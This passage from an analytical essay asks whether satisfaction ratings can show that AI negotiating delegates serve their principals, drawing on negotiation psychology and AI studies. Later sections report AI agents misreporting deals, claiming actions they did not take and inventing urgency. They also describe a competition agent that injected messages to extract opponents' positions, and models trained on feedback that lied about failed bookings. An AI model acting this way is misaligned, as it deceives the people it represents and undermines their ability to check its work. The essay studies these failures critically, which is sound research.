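Reflection may also make judgement worse. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked a set of posters, then let all the students choose one to keep. Weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen. Most people failed to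 notice and went on to explain a choice they had not made. A tenant who is already bound by her lease would like it to be a good one, and an hour of reflection gives her time to find reasons to think it is.

These experiments are stronger evidence against asking for reasons than against supplying facts. The students got no new information about the posters, and the people with the wrong photograph had missed the key fact, that it was the wrong one. Wilson and colleagues also judged the students' choices by their later satisfaction, but someone who holds this view would not accept satisfaction as the final test. An investigator could tell the tenant about the $1,850 and ask whether she would still sign, without requiring her to justify her answer. She would still want to be content, so her answer might depend on how the investigator put the question, for instance on whether the tenant knew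 which of two leases was hers.

### A judgement stable enough to measure

Informed judgements can also change over time. Petersen imagines someone who learns that a happy period of their life rested on a deception and concludes that the period went badly. Later, with the same information but different values, they conclude that it went well. Both judgements meet Sumner's conditions, and his theory does not explicitly settle which one has authority.

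If the tenant regrets her lease in March but is glad of it in October because a job offer in another city has fallen through, her later verdict is better informed. If only her values have changed, it isn't obvious which verdict should take priority, and an investigator would have to decide in advance when to ask her. Reflection also has no natural end. Frankfurt remarks that only common sense, and perhaps "a saving fatigue", stops a person from questioning each desire in the light of a higher-order one, but he thinks a decisive commitment can end this questioning without being arbitrary. A tenant who has heard the main facts and firmly decided that she would sign again has reflected enough for most purposes.

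Satisfaction can stand in for that judgement only if principals who would endorse their deals tend to rate them differently from those who would not. Suppose that 80 out of 100 principals would endorse. If 90% of each group give high ratings, 72 of the 90 principals who do so would endorse. That is 80%, the same share as among all 100, so a high rating is no evidence of endorsement, even though most principals are satisfied and most would endorse. If instead only 30% of those who would not endorse give high ratings, 92% of the 78 principals with high ratings would endorse, compared with 36% of the 22 with low ratings.

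The judgement must also be stable enough for a rating to correlate with it. Suppose that principals gave their considered verdicts twice, two weeks apart and with no new facts, and the two sets correlated at only .50. Random error limits the expected correlation between a rating and one set of verdicts to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of .50 for the verdicts and the .86 that Curhan and colleagues found for the SVI's instrumental scale, the expected maximum is √(.86 × .50), or about .66, even if satisfaction and endorsement themselves were perfectly correlated. A developer who found a correlation of .40 could not tell how much of the shortfall came from the ratings and how much from unsteady verdicts unless they had asked for the verdicts more than once.

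## Do satisfaction ratings follow the terms of the deal?

A satisfaction rating can warn of a poor deal only if people who get worse terms tend to give lower ratings. That tendency was weak among the MIT students in the SVI's validation study, where the points they earned correlated at only .25 with their feelings about the outcome. Earlier and later experiments suggest this is because people judge a price by comparing it with another figure, and those who agree on the same price may use quite different figures. The participants in most of these experiments bargained for themselves or imagined doing this, so applying the results to someone who sent a delegate is an inference.

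### Expectations and targets

Before a negotiation, people usually have some idea of how it will turn out. Oliver, Balakrishnan and Barry (1994), in *Outcome Satisfaction in Negotiation*, tested the theory that negotiators judge a result partly by how far it beats or falls short of this expectation. Psychologists call the gap expectancy disconfirmation. The model has two parts:

satisfaction = a × result + b × (result − expectation) + constant

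A person puts weight a on the result itself and weight b on the gap. Oliver and colleagues found that the gap correlated with satisfaction.

Suppose a and b are equal. One tenant expected a monthly rent of $1,850 and agrees to $1,900, $50 more than she expected. Another expected $2,100 and agrees to $1,980, $120 less than she expected. The model predicts that the second tenant will be more satisfied, although she pays $80 a month more than the first. If both had expected the same rent, the one with the cheaper lease would be more satisfied. Ratings can therefore follow the terms closely among people with similar expectations but hardly at all in a group whose expectations vary.

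High expectations can also lead to better deals, which makes satisfaction ratings even harder to interpret. If a tenant's satisfaction depends equally on how much she saves and on the difference between that and what she expected to save, raising her expectations by $100 a month will leave her less satisfied unless it also saves her at least $50 more a month.

*Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) reports experiments in which some negotiators focused on their target, the price they hoped for, and others on their lower bound, or reservation value. Those who focused on the target got better prices but were less satisfied with them. Anyone who chose between the two approaches by average satisfaction would have chosen the one that got worse prices.

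In the last experiment, the researchers reminded negotiators of their lower bound after the bargaining was over. This raised the satisfaction of those who had focused on their targets, and better outcomes again went with higher satisfaction. The reminder could not have changed the price, only what negotiators compared it with. A delegate could raise the tenant's satisfaction in the same way by ending its report with a reminder that she had been willing to pay $2,000. The reminder would be true and might even help her judge the rent, but she would not learn about the $1,850 from it.

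### Other buyers and the seller's limit

People also compare their deals with other people's. Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004), in *What makes negotiators happy*, studied these comparisons in five experiments. In the first, students bargained in pairs over a used truck. The buyer could get another truck for $5,500, and the seller could sell to someone else for $3,500. Afterwards the experimenter pretended to have forgotten a questionnaire and began the debriefing by asking one pair to announce its price. Some groups heard a price of $5,500 (or $5,250 in one session), and others heard $4,500.

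Buyers who had heard the high price averaged 12.9 for satisfaction, compared with 11.8 for buyers who had heard the low one. Each figure is the sum of two ratings on 11-point scales, one for the outcome and one for the process. Sellers showed the reverse, averaging 11.8 after hearing the high price and 12.9 after hearing the low one. The evidence is a little weaker than the researchers' account suggests, because both differences are significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. Also, groups of about 20 pairs heard the same announcement together, so anything else peculiar to a group could have affected its ratings.

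In the second experiment, 156 students reached an agreement in the same exercise, and nobody announced a price. They predicted their price beforehand. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction, estimated their counterpart's limit and judged how well they had done compared with others in the same role. The table shows how much of the variation in satisfaction each kind of information explained, adjusted for the number of predictors.

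| Information used to predict satisfaction | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Price and the counterpart's estimated gain | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Price and its distance from the expected price | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| How well they thought they had done compared with others | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| All of these | 21.1% | 18.5% |

Buyers' prices barely predicted their satisfaction. Expectations helped predict buyers' satisfaction but did not help predict sellers', so the study only partly supports expectancy disconfirmation theory. The best predictor was how well the students thought they had done compared with others. But they did not know what the others had paid, so a student who felt pleased may have assumed that the deal was better than most. The price may also have mattered less to them than a rent would, because nobody had to pay it.

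The remaining experiments used an imaginary purchase. In one, 265 people at a train station read that they had bought an old coin for $80 and would have paid up to $110. Some also read how little the seller would have accepted, which is the sort of fact the tenant lacks. In another, 155 students read similar versions. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 9 for people who had no other information. The second column shows the buyer's share of the possible gain. For example, if the buyer gained $30 and the seller gained $10, the buyer's share was 75%.

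| Lowest price the seller would have accepted | Share of the gain captured | Train station | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Unknown | 5.68 | |
| $80 | 100% | | 6.04 |
| $70 | 75% | 4.73 | 5.36 |
| $50 | 50% | | 2.77 |
| $30 | 38% | 3.10 | |

Every respondent had paid $80 for the same coin. Once they knew the lowest price the seller would have accepted, their ratings were lower the more they could have saved. This gives some support for using ratings, because it suggests that people will mark down a poor deal if they can recognise it as one.

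However, even buyers who had captured 75% of the gain gave lower ratings at the train station than those who knew nothing about the seller's limit. That difference could be due to chance (p = .083), but the researchers found the same pattern when they analysed all the groups together and allowed for what respondents thought the coin was worth. They suggest that any mention of the seller's gain makes buyers think about the money they could have saved. If so, a rating of 5 from someone who knows the counterpart's limit may reflect a better deal than a 6 from someone who doesn't. A developer should compare ratings only between principals who had the same information.

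Suspecting that a better deal was possible can lower a negotiator's satisfaction, just as knowing it can. Novemsky and Schweitzer cite an earlier experiment in which negotiators were less satisfied when the counterpart accepted their first offer at once, even when they had earned more. Immediate acceptance may be good news about the terms, but it also suggests that the negotiator could have asked for more.

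A friend's price had a different effect from the seller's limit. People at the train station who read that a friend had paid $100 for a similar coin gave an average satisfaction rating of 7.31, compared with 4.41 for those whose friend had paid $60. In the fifth experiment, some of the 202 airport passengers also read an expert's appraisal of their coin. The average rating was 6.62 with an appraisal of $120, 4.67 with no appraisal and 2.88 with an appraisal of $45. The appraisal also reduced the influence of the friend's price, which shifted satisfaction by 2.6 points without an appraisal and 1.6 points with the high one, but made no significant difference with the low one.

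### A counterpart who claims to want the same things

When a deal covers several issues, the price alone is not enough to judge whether the deal is good. The parties may have missed a trade that would have helped both, or they may have made the trade and one party kept the benefit. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) examines a lie that a person or a negotiating program could use to keep that benefit.

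Their example involves three apples and three oranges. A man values every piece of fruit at $5, while a woman values apples at $10 each and does not want oranges. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the rest, which gives each $20 in value. But if she claims to like all fruit equally, three pieces each looks like an even split. She takes the apples, worth $30 to her, and he accepts the oranges, worth $15 to him. He knows what he got and what it is worth to him, but not that he could have done better.

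To test whether people would fall for this, the researchers asked 75 people online to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Each participant read a conversation that ended with an opponent making the same offer, so those who read the lie did not get worse terms than the others. The conversations differed only in what the opponent said about its own preferences.

| What the opponent said about its preferences | Would accept | Fairness (out of 5) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
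|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the same preferences as the participant | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Told the truth | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 |
| Said nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 |

The differences in acceptance and fairness between the lie and the truth were statistically significant, but the difference in satisfaction was not quite significant (p = .065). The evidence that the lie made people more satisfied is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made them more willing to accept.

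The acceptance figures are also more useful for thinking about endorsement. The people who heard the truth knew that the opponent was keeping most of the benefit of a trade, and 58% of them would have taken the offer anyway. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 30 in every 100 people would accept the offer after the lie but refuse it if they knew the truth. With only 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 53. The participants could also refuse the offer, whereas the tenant already has a lease.

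The tenant's landlord could tell a similar lie. If he had already booked painters for the whole building, he could pretend that repainting was a costly concession and ask for a longer lease in return. The tenant might be satisfied with this deal even if she knew the going rent for every flat in the street.

### Four markets at once

Anthropic's Project Deal collected ratings from people whose AI agents had done all the bargaining. In December 2025, 69 employees each had a $100 budget, which the company later paid as a gift card, adjusted for what their agents had bought and sold. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack. In the market whose deals were honored, they traded goods worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

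The company had also set up three other markets with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Because the assignment was random, differences in results between the models could not come from who chose them. Participants could watch two of the markets on Slack, but Anthropic did not tell them how the markets differed or which one was real. It showed them their results from all four, asked for their opinions, and only then revealed that the goods would change hands according to one of the all-Opus markets.

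Opus was the better negotiator. It sold one participant's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and Haiku sold it for $35. These gaps were unusually large. Across 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broader analysis used all 782 deals from the four markets to separate the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's.

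The table shows the main economic results alongside the participants' opinions. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Anthropic's published figures. Each range covers the possible true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
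| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 higher |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.217 higher | −0.3 to +0.7 |
| Participants who ranked the Opus results higher | 17 of 28 (61%) | 41% to 79% |

The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so the price differences were a noticeable share of a typical deal. These differences are less certain than the random assignment might suggest, because the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding promising partners, the analysis may overstate how much it gained by haggling.

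The ranking in the last row comes from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Participants also rated the fairness of each deal, with averages of 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents.

### Did the participants fail to notice?

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model got worse deals but did not seem to notice. It warned that if such gaps arose in real markets, the people who were worse off might not realise it. The company also said it had not designed the experiment to examine this in depth, and the results leave considerable room for other explanations.

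The satisfaction result is too imprecise to show whether Opus and Haiku users were equally satisfied. If the model had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the observed 0.217 points about 38% of the time. The true difference could have been 0.7 points in favor of Opus, which would be substantial on a scale from 1 to 7, or Haiku users could have been slightly happier.

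A weak link between terms and satisfaction would produce a difference of about 0.2. Suppose that Opus improved prices by half a standard deviation, that ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that prices correlated with ratings at .25, as points did with the SVI's instrumental score. The expected difference would be 0.25 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.19 points. Anthropic would have needed roughly ten times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.217.

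The ranking is just as inconclusive. If people had no preference between the models' results, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur in about a third of experiments of this size. But the same split would also be unsurprising if 75% of people in general preferred the Opus results. An experiment would need about 170 people to have a good chance of distinguishing a true preference of 61% from an even split.

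The fairness ratings look more precise, but the scale makes them hard to interpret. A 1 meant the deal was unfair to one party, a 7 meant it was unfair to the other, and a 4 meant it was fair. An average of 4 can therefore mean that everyone thought the deals were fair, or that equal numbers thought them unfair in opposite directions. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, the averages could have hidden the effect Anthropic was looking for. Participants might have given 3.5 to deals in which an Opus agent sold at a high price and 4.5 to deals in which it bought at a low one, and the average would still have been 4. The distance of each rating from 4 would be more informative than the average.

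Ratings of individual deals also miss the stronger model's clearest advantage, that it made more deals. A participant whose Haiku agent failed to sell a lamp had no lamp deal to rate. Participants could take an unsold lamp into account in the overall ranking, but only 28 people could compare the two models this way.

Missing answers add further uncertainty. Of the 69 participants, 61 reached the survey's ranking questions and 52 finished. The 17 who did not finish may have been busy, bored or unimpressed, so their absence could have skewed the results in either direction. The respondents were employees rating their own company's product. Many were enthusiastic, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. General enthusiasm could have raised the ratings for both models and left less room for a difference between them.

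### Noticing and not minding

Participants in Project Deal had more to compare than most principals would. They had seen four sets of results for the same belongings, while the tenant has only one lease. The owner of the ruby could presumably see that it had sold for $65 in one market and $35 in another. So ignorance of the alternatives is a less obvious explanation for their similar ratings than it would be in the tenant's case.

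Still, participants could have looked at all the results and missed the pattern. They averaged about 23 deals each across the four markets and did not know which model had made them. Prices varied much more between different goods than between models for the same item. Someone who had sold a bike, bought some books and failed to sell a lamp would not easily detect an average advantage of two or three dollars.

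Others may have noticed and not minded. For a participant who made the average number of deals, Opus's price advantages as seller and buyer add up to about $15 in one market. Many people would not let $15 spoil an event they had enjoyed, especially when it went to a colleague. One participant had told Claude that they wanted colleagues to think of them as nice, not as a haggler, and hoped to help people explore new hobbies. For that person, getting the highest possible price from a colleague might even make a deal worse. Anthropic's later Project Swap partly avoided this problem by scoring agents against the participants' own rankings of books.

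A bike owner who knows that another agent got $65, and is still glad to have cleared the hallway for $38, approves of the deal after taking the higher price into account. An owner who overlooked the higher price may be just as glad without having considered it. Both could rate the deal 6 out of 7, but the rating would be good evidence of endorsement from the first owner and weak evidence from the second.

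The coin experiments give a rough idea of how much people mind when they notice that a better deal was possible. Learning that the seller would have taken $70 for an $80 coin, a missed saving of 12.5%, lowered satisfaction by 0.95 points on a nine-point scale, or about 0.7 on a seven-point scale. In Project Deal, Haiku's disadvantage as a buyer was about 12% of the average price, but the estimated difference in satisfaction was only 0.2. This suggests the employees noticed less or minded less than the people at the train station. The comparison is loose, because both satisfaction figures are uncertain and a few dollars may matter less than the same percentage of a larger sum.

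Participants may therefore have rated the two models similarly because many did not notice the difference in prices, because they noticed but did not care, or because of a mixture of the two. Asking them which market had given them better prices would have helped to identify those who noticed, and those who answered correctly could then have been asked whether they cared.

### What a rating would need behind it

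A principal can give a poor deal a low rating only if she can tell it is poor. For a single item with a market price, a reliable appraisal may be enough, as it was for the airport passengers. The tenant could use the rents of similar flats in the same way, as long as those flats were in similar condition and had leases of similar length.

She could tell from market prices whether $1,900 was a normal rent, but not whether this landlord would have taken less. She would need her delegate's record of the offers it turned down to learn that. Even that record would omit any terms the landlord never mentioned, and a more detailed questionnaire could not supply them either.

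To judge a deal with several issues, she would also need to know what the landlord gave up in exchange for the longer lease. A delegate could check some of his claims, for instance by asking about planned building work, but not everything he said about his priorities.

Ratings of completed deals also leave out deals that fell through. If a delegate had failed to renew the lease at a rent the tenant would gladly have paid, she would have no lease to rate. A developer who collected ratings only after successful negotiations could therefore prefer a delegate that closed a few pleasing deals to one that closed many good ones. Principals would also need to know about failed negotiations, including the best offer their delegate refused.

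Finally, someone has to choose which comparisons the principal sees. Novemsky and Schweitzer point out that a car seller can pick a flattering example from many past sales. A delegate with access to local rents could do the same by mentioning a neighbour who pays $2,000 and leaving out another who pays $1,850. Both rents would be accurate, but they would probably produce different ratings of the same lease. A fairer summary would report the middle and spread of rents for all comparable flats, using a rule the developer fixed before the negotiation began.

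## Do the ratings keep their meaning when an AI delegate negotiated?

The tenant was absent while her delegate bargained, and most of what she knows about the conversation comes from the delegate's report. Some of the SVI's 16 questions therefore don't fit her situation, and the report may shape her answers to the rest.

### The sixteen questions for an absent principal

The four questions about the instrumental outcome lose the least meaning when an AI delegate negotiates. The lease binds the tenant, and she can say whether she is satisfied with its terms or feels that she lost. The questions about balance and standards are harder for her because she did not see how the landlord reacted to each proposal, as her neighbour did when he renewed his own lease in person. She needs facts about the landlord's side and comparable flats before she answers them.

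The questions about the self mostly no longer apply. The tenant took no part in the conversation, so it gave her no reason to feel more or less competent as a negotiator. She might feel clever for having briefed her delegate well, but that differs from pride in bargaining, so a researcher could not compare her answer with the neighbour's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that full delegation may also take away the satisfaction people get from making decisions themselves, though they did not measure this. A principal might therefore give a low self score because she had nothing to be proud of, even if her delegate did well.

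Two of these questions become useful again if they are about the delegate's conduct. The delegate spoke in the tenant's name, so if it told the landlord that she was desperate to stay, she may feel embarrassed when she next meets him. If it invented an offer on another flat, it may have violated one of her principles. She can judge its conduct only after reading the conversation or an honest account of it.

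The process questions are ambiguous because there were two conversations, one between the tenant and her delegate and one between the delegate and the landlord. When asked whether the other side listened to her concerns, the tenant may well answer about her conversation with the delegate. Even a correct answer about the landlord can mislead. Suppose she told her delegate in confidence that she might have to move for work. A discreet delegate would keep this from the landlord, so he could hardly take it into account, and a low rating for his consideration would reflect the delegate's good service. Her rating of how easy it was to reach agreement is also hard to interpret, because it was easy for her whether her delegate argued for two hundred messages or gave in at once.

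The tenant can answer the relationship questions because she already knows her landlord, but her answers will mostly reflect the years before the renewal. A researcher could ask her the same questions before and after the negotiation to see whether her answers changed. A principal who rents from a stranger has no impression of the landlord to report and may give her impression of the delegate instead.

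The table suggests what to do with each question. The new wordings are illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

| SVI question in brief | Treatment | Possible wording for a principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental outcome** | | |
| Satisfied with own outcome | Keep | Unchanged |
| Satisfied with the balance of outcomes | Keep, with facts about the counterpart's side | Unchanged |
| Felt that one lost | Reword | Do you feel that you lost out under these terms? |
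| Terms fit standards | Keep, with facts about comparable deals | Unchanged |
| **Self** | | |
| Lost face | Reword | Did your delegate say anything in your name that embarrasses you? |
| Felt competent as a negotiator | Drop | |
| Kept to one's principles | Reword | Did your delegate act in keeping with your principles? |
| Effect on self-image | Drop | |
| **Process** | | |
| Counterpart listened | Split in two | Did your delegate listen to you? Did the landlord listen to your delegate? |
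| Process was fair | Reword, and ask only with the conversation in view | Did your delegate and the landlord deal fairly with each other? |
| Ease of reaching agreement | Drop, or ask separately about the service | |
| Counterpart considered one's wishes | Reword | Did your delegate give your wishes the weight you wanted? |
| **Relationship** | | |
| Impression of, satisfaction with and trust in the counterpart (three questions) | Ask before and after; drop for strangers | Unchanged |
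| Good foundation for the future | Keep if the parties will deal again | Unchanged |

A developer who used the original questions instead could get a higher score without any improvement in the deal. Suppose the tenant and her neighbour have identical leases and like the terms equally, so both average 5.5 on the instrumental questions. The neighbour's global score was 4.25, partly because he found the landlord curt. The tenant marks the self questions a neutral 4. She averages 6.5 on the process questions because she answers them with her attentive delegate in mind, and 5 on the relationship questions because of years of friendly chats on the stairs. Her global score is (5.5 + 4.0 + 6.5 + 5.0) ÷ 4 = 5.25, one point above the neighbour's. The developer might conclude that delegating improves negotiations, although the landlord may have been just as curt to the delegate.

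If principals answered "NA" to the questions that do not apply, they would avoid some of this confusion but leave fewer answers to average. The self scale had a reliability of .63 with four questions. If the two reworded questions correlated as weakly as the original four did, a two-question scale would have a reliability of about .46. They might correlate more strongly, since both would concern the delegate's conduct, but they would then measure something the original scale did not. A questionnaire for principals would need its own validation.

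### Whom researchers have asked

The largest use of the SVI with AI negotiators was in a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Every agent then negotiated with every other agent in three exercises: the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The researchers judged each agent on the value it claimed, the value it created with its counterpart, the number of turns it needed, and the counterpart's subjective value.

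The counterpart in most of these negotiations was another AI agent, so an AI agent filled in the SVI. To see whether AI answers resembled human ones, the researchers also had 259 people negotiate against the agents, 1,550 times in total, and complete the SVI each time. Human and AI scores correlated at .54, and the researchers conclude that people and AI agents perceive subjective value similarly.

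A correlation of .54 is moderate, with one set of scores accounting for about 29% of the variation in the other. The researchers plotted one point for each human participant, with the person's score on one axis and an AI score on the other. If the two scores came from opposite sides of the same negotiations, some of the correlation may reflect only that both sides give higher ratings when they reach a deal.

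The study's regressions suggest that the AI ratings depended heavily on reaching a deal. The researchers scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Across all the negotiations over the chair, an agent with 100 more points for warmth received ratings about 0.5 points higher from its counterpart, but the difference was only 0.02 points among negotiations that ended in a deal. After a deal, AI counterparts almost always gave a rating near 5.7. The standard deviation of these ratings was about 0.15, compared with 1.14 across all the negotiations. Such ratings would provide very little evidence about which of two completed deals was better, even for the side that gave them.

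The ratings are even weaker evidence of whether the principal on the other side endorses the deal. If the landlord had filled in the SVI after dealing with the tenant's delegate, a high score would mean that he liked the bargaining and its result, which might be because the delegate was pleasant or because it conceded on rent. In the competition's lease and job exercises, warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals. But among completed deals, a warmth score 100 points higher was associated with earning about 61 fewer points, or roughly 3% of a typical result.

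One entry, "Inject+Voss", shows how far the two sides' interests can diverge. It sent messages that tricked opposing AI agents into revealing their bargaining positions, then pressed them with a pointed question whenever they offered less than they had revealed. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. A principal who saw only the terms might be delighted with this delegate, but might be ashamed of it after reading the messages. The agent with the best combined performance, whose instructions called for extensive preparation, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart ratings. A delegate can therefore serve both sides well, but we can't tell from a counterpart's rating whether it has served its principal well.

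The people who wrote the agents' instructions were the closest to being principals in the competition. They completed personality questionnaires, and some also bargained against other people's agents and rated that experience. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report asking them how they felt about the deals their own agents struck.

More recent studies have used the SVI or ideas from it for other purposes. *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (2026) gave the inventory to 100 people who role-played a job negotiation in pairs over web chat. Halfway through, one person in each pair learned that their alternative to a deal had changed. The researchers built the exercise as a testbed for AI coaching, but the participants bargained for themselves. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), the only negotiators were AI models, which bargained over prices with each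 other. The researchers added a subjective measure because of Curhan and colleagues' findings. The measure covers, among other things, whether a side's demands were met and whether it would deal with the other side again. In Liu's benchmark, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a fixed program plays the principal.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) comes closer to the case of a person who relies on an AI system. In the study, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked with either an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes, and answered questions based on the SVI before and after.

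One of these questions asked about trust in the mediator, whereas the SVI asks about trust in the counterpart. Average trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI mediator and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human one. Students who talked to the AI mediator also felt better prepared to stay true to their principles. These ratings are reasonable measures of preparation, but the students gave them before anyone had negotiated. They are evidence that people can form a favourable opinion of an AI helper within ten minutes, before there are any terms to judge.

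Two studies surveyed people after an AI system had bargained for them, though neither used the SVI. In Project Deal, employees rated how satisfying and fair they found the deals their agents had struck. Zhu and colleagues asked players in their chip-trading games how satisfied they were with their trading outcomes and, in separate questions, whether they trusted the Delegate's decisions and were satisfied with them. Asking about the outcome and the delegate separately is sensible, and a questionnaire for principals could do the same.

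On each turn, though, players could use the Delegate or act for themselves. They used it for 48.5% of proposals on average, and about a third never used it for a proposal. A player's satisfaction with the outcome therefore reflected both the Delegate's trades and their own. Players could also read the Delegate's reasons for each move and had exact values for their chips, so they knew much more about their results than the tenant knows about hers. None of these studies used the SVI to ask principals about deals that an AI system had made entirely on their behalf.

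### When the delegate reports on its own work

Even well-chosen questions will not help if the principal has a false idea of what happened. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI negotiators mislead the people they represent. They ran their test framework, PRESENT, 11,200 times across seven games and eight AI models. The games included splitting $100, selling a bicycle and dividing camping supplies.

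In half of the runs, the agents had only written instructions. In the other half, one agent also had a user, played by another AI model, who knew their own preferences and could talk to the agent privately. The agent interviewed the user at the start, could consult them between offers, and needed their consent to a deal. The user never saw what the two agents wrote to each other. A third model then compared what the agent told its user with the negotiation and looked for misconduct.

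It found misconduct towards the user in 14.3% of the runs with a user. The table shows how often each kind occurred. In every row, GPT-5.6 Terra has the lowest rate and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest.

| Conduct towards the user | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported something inconsistent with the negotiation, or left out an important alternative | 13.0% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
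| Claimed to have done something it had not done | 3.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Pressed the user with a false claim of urgency | 2.5% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Any of these | 14.3% | 1.6% | 50.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a large effect on the average, which is about 9% for the other seven models. GPT-5.6 Terra also played the user in every run, so its low rate comes from conversations with a copy of itself, which may not be typical. The rates also depend on the judging model, which could have missed some false statements or wrongly flagged others.

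In one game, an agent pushed its user to accept a price by saying that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had not said that. A user who consented after such a message would think the only alternative was no deal, when a better price might have been available. The category for false reports also covers omissions. If the landlord had offered the tenant's delegate the $1,850 terms and the delegate left them out of its report, the report would count as misreporting even if every sentence in it was true.

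The agents also misrepresented users to the other side. In 17.35% of runs with a user, an agent presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand, compared with 2.92% of runs without a user. One user described a target as strong but not a hard minimum and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the counterpart that the target was "non-negotiable". If the tenant's delegate did this over the repainting, the landlord might think the tenant was stubborn, and she would not know why he had become less friendly.

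A tenant who briefs her delegate and then leaves it alone most resembles the users in one of the researchers' variations, who answered questions at the start but afterwards sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". Their agents misbehaved towards them in 8.8% of runs, almost the same rate as when users sent only stock replies from the beginning (8.6%). A principal who takes little part can therefore still receive false reports. Unlike the tenant, however, who learned the terms afterwards, these users received messages during the bargaining and had to consent at the end.

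PRESENT found almost no correlation (.03) between an agent's misreporting to its user and its payout, which gives little support to the idea that agents mislead users to cover up poor results. Scoring the terms against the principal's priorities would therefore not reveal which agents had given false reports. Ratings might not reveal them either, since a user who believes a false report has no reason to rate the agent lower.

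Pan and colleagues did not collect satisfaction ratings, and ratings from simulated users would have been poor evidence of how people feel. PRESENT shows that an agent's report can be false, but not how often people would notice or how much a false report would raise their ratings.

Differences in how often models misreport deals matter most to a developer comparing delegates, because they can bias the ratings in favour of one delegate. Suppose that each false report makes the deal sound better and raises a person's rating by one point on a seven-point scale. A delegate that misreported 46% of its deals would then gain about 0.45 points on average over one that misreported 1.3%. That is twice the difference in satisfaction between the two models in Project Deal. The developer could easily choose the less honest delegate, believing that customers preferred it.

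### Ratings as a training target

The problem grows if the developer trains the delegate on the ratings principals give it. Over many deals, this training makes behaviour followed by high ratings more common, regardless of why the principal was pleased. It can therefore reward the delegate for giving a gloomy forecast before the negotiation as readily as for getting a lower rent.

It may be much easier to raise the tenant's rating by managing her expectations than by negotiating a lower rent. In the equal-weights version of Oliver and colleagues' model, persuading her beforehand to expect a monthly rent $100 higher raises her rating as much as getting $50 a month off the lease. Unlike the discount, which the landlord will resist, the warning will meet no opposition. Training can favour gloomy forecasts simply because they precede higher ratings, even if the delegate doesn't intend to deceive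 anyone.

A developer can get a similar result without any training by trying several versions of a delegate and keeping the one that gets the best ratings. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe a systematic way to do this search, in which a researcher chooses which outcomes to maximise and varies an agent's warmth and dominance on continuous scales to find the best settings. These outcomes could include the value the agent claims, the value it creates and the counterpart's subjective value. They expect that the best settings for one outcome may differ sharply from the best for another.

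The method is mainly meant for testing theories of negotiation, and it would suit that well, but it is also meant to guide the design of agents that negotiate for people. A developer could add the principal's satisfaction to the list, although Vaccaro and Curhan do not suggest this. The search would then find whatever negotiating manner pleased principals most, whether or not it got them better terms.

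The negotiation competition gives some idea of how people instruct agents when ratings count. Its ranking included counterparts' ratings, and one entrant told an agent that it was a therapist rather than a negotiator and that rapport came before any other goal. Another told an agent to act as if it had no interest in its own gain, and at one point to offer $0 for a table. These agents were trying to please the other side, but a developer could write similar instructions for pleasing a principal. When there was a deal, warmth added almost nothing to the ratings the AI counterparts gave, so they may have been harder to charm than people are.

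Language models have shown the same tendency in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, where the booking system returned errors, the assistant learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because they gave their ratings before they could find out otherwise. Models also learned to manipulate only users who responded well to it and to behave properly with the rest, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average across users. The models are old by now, but the incentive is the same for any delegate that is rated before the principal can check its report.

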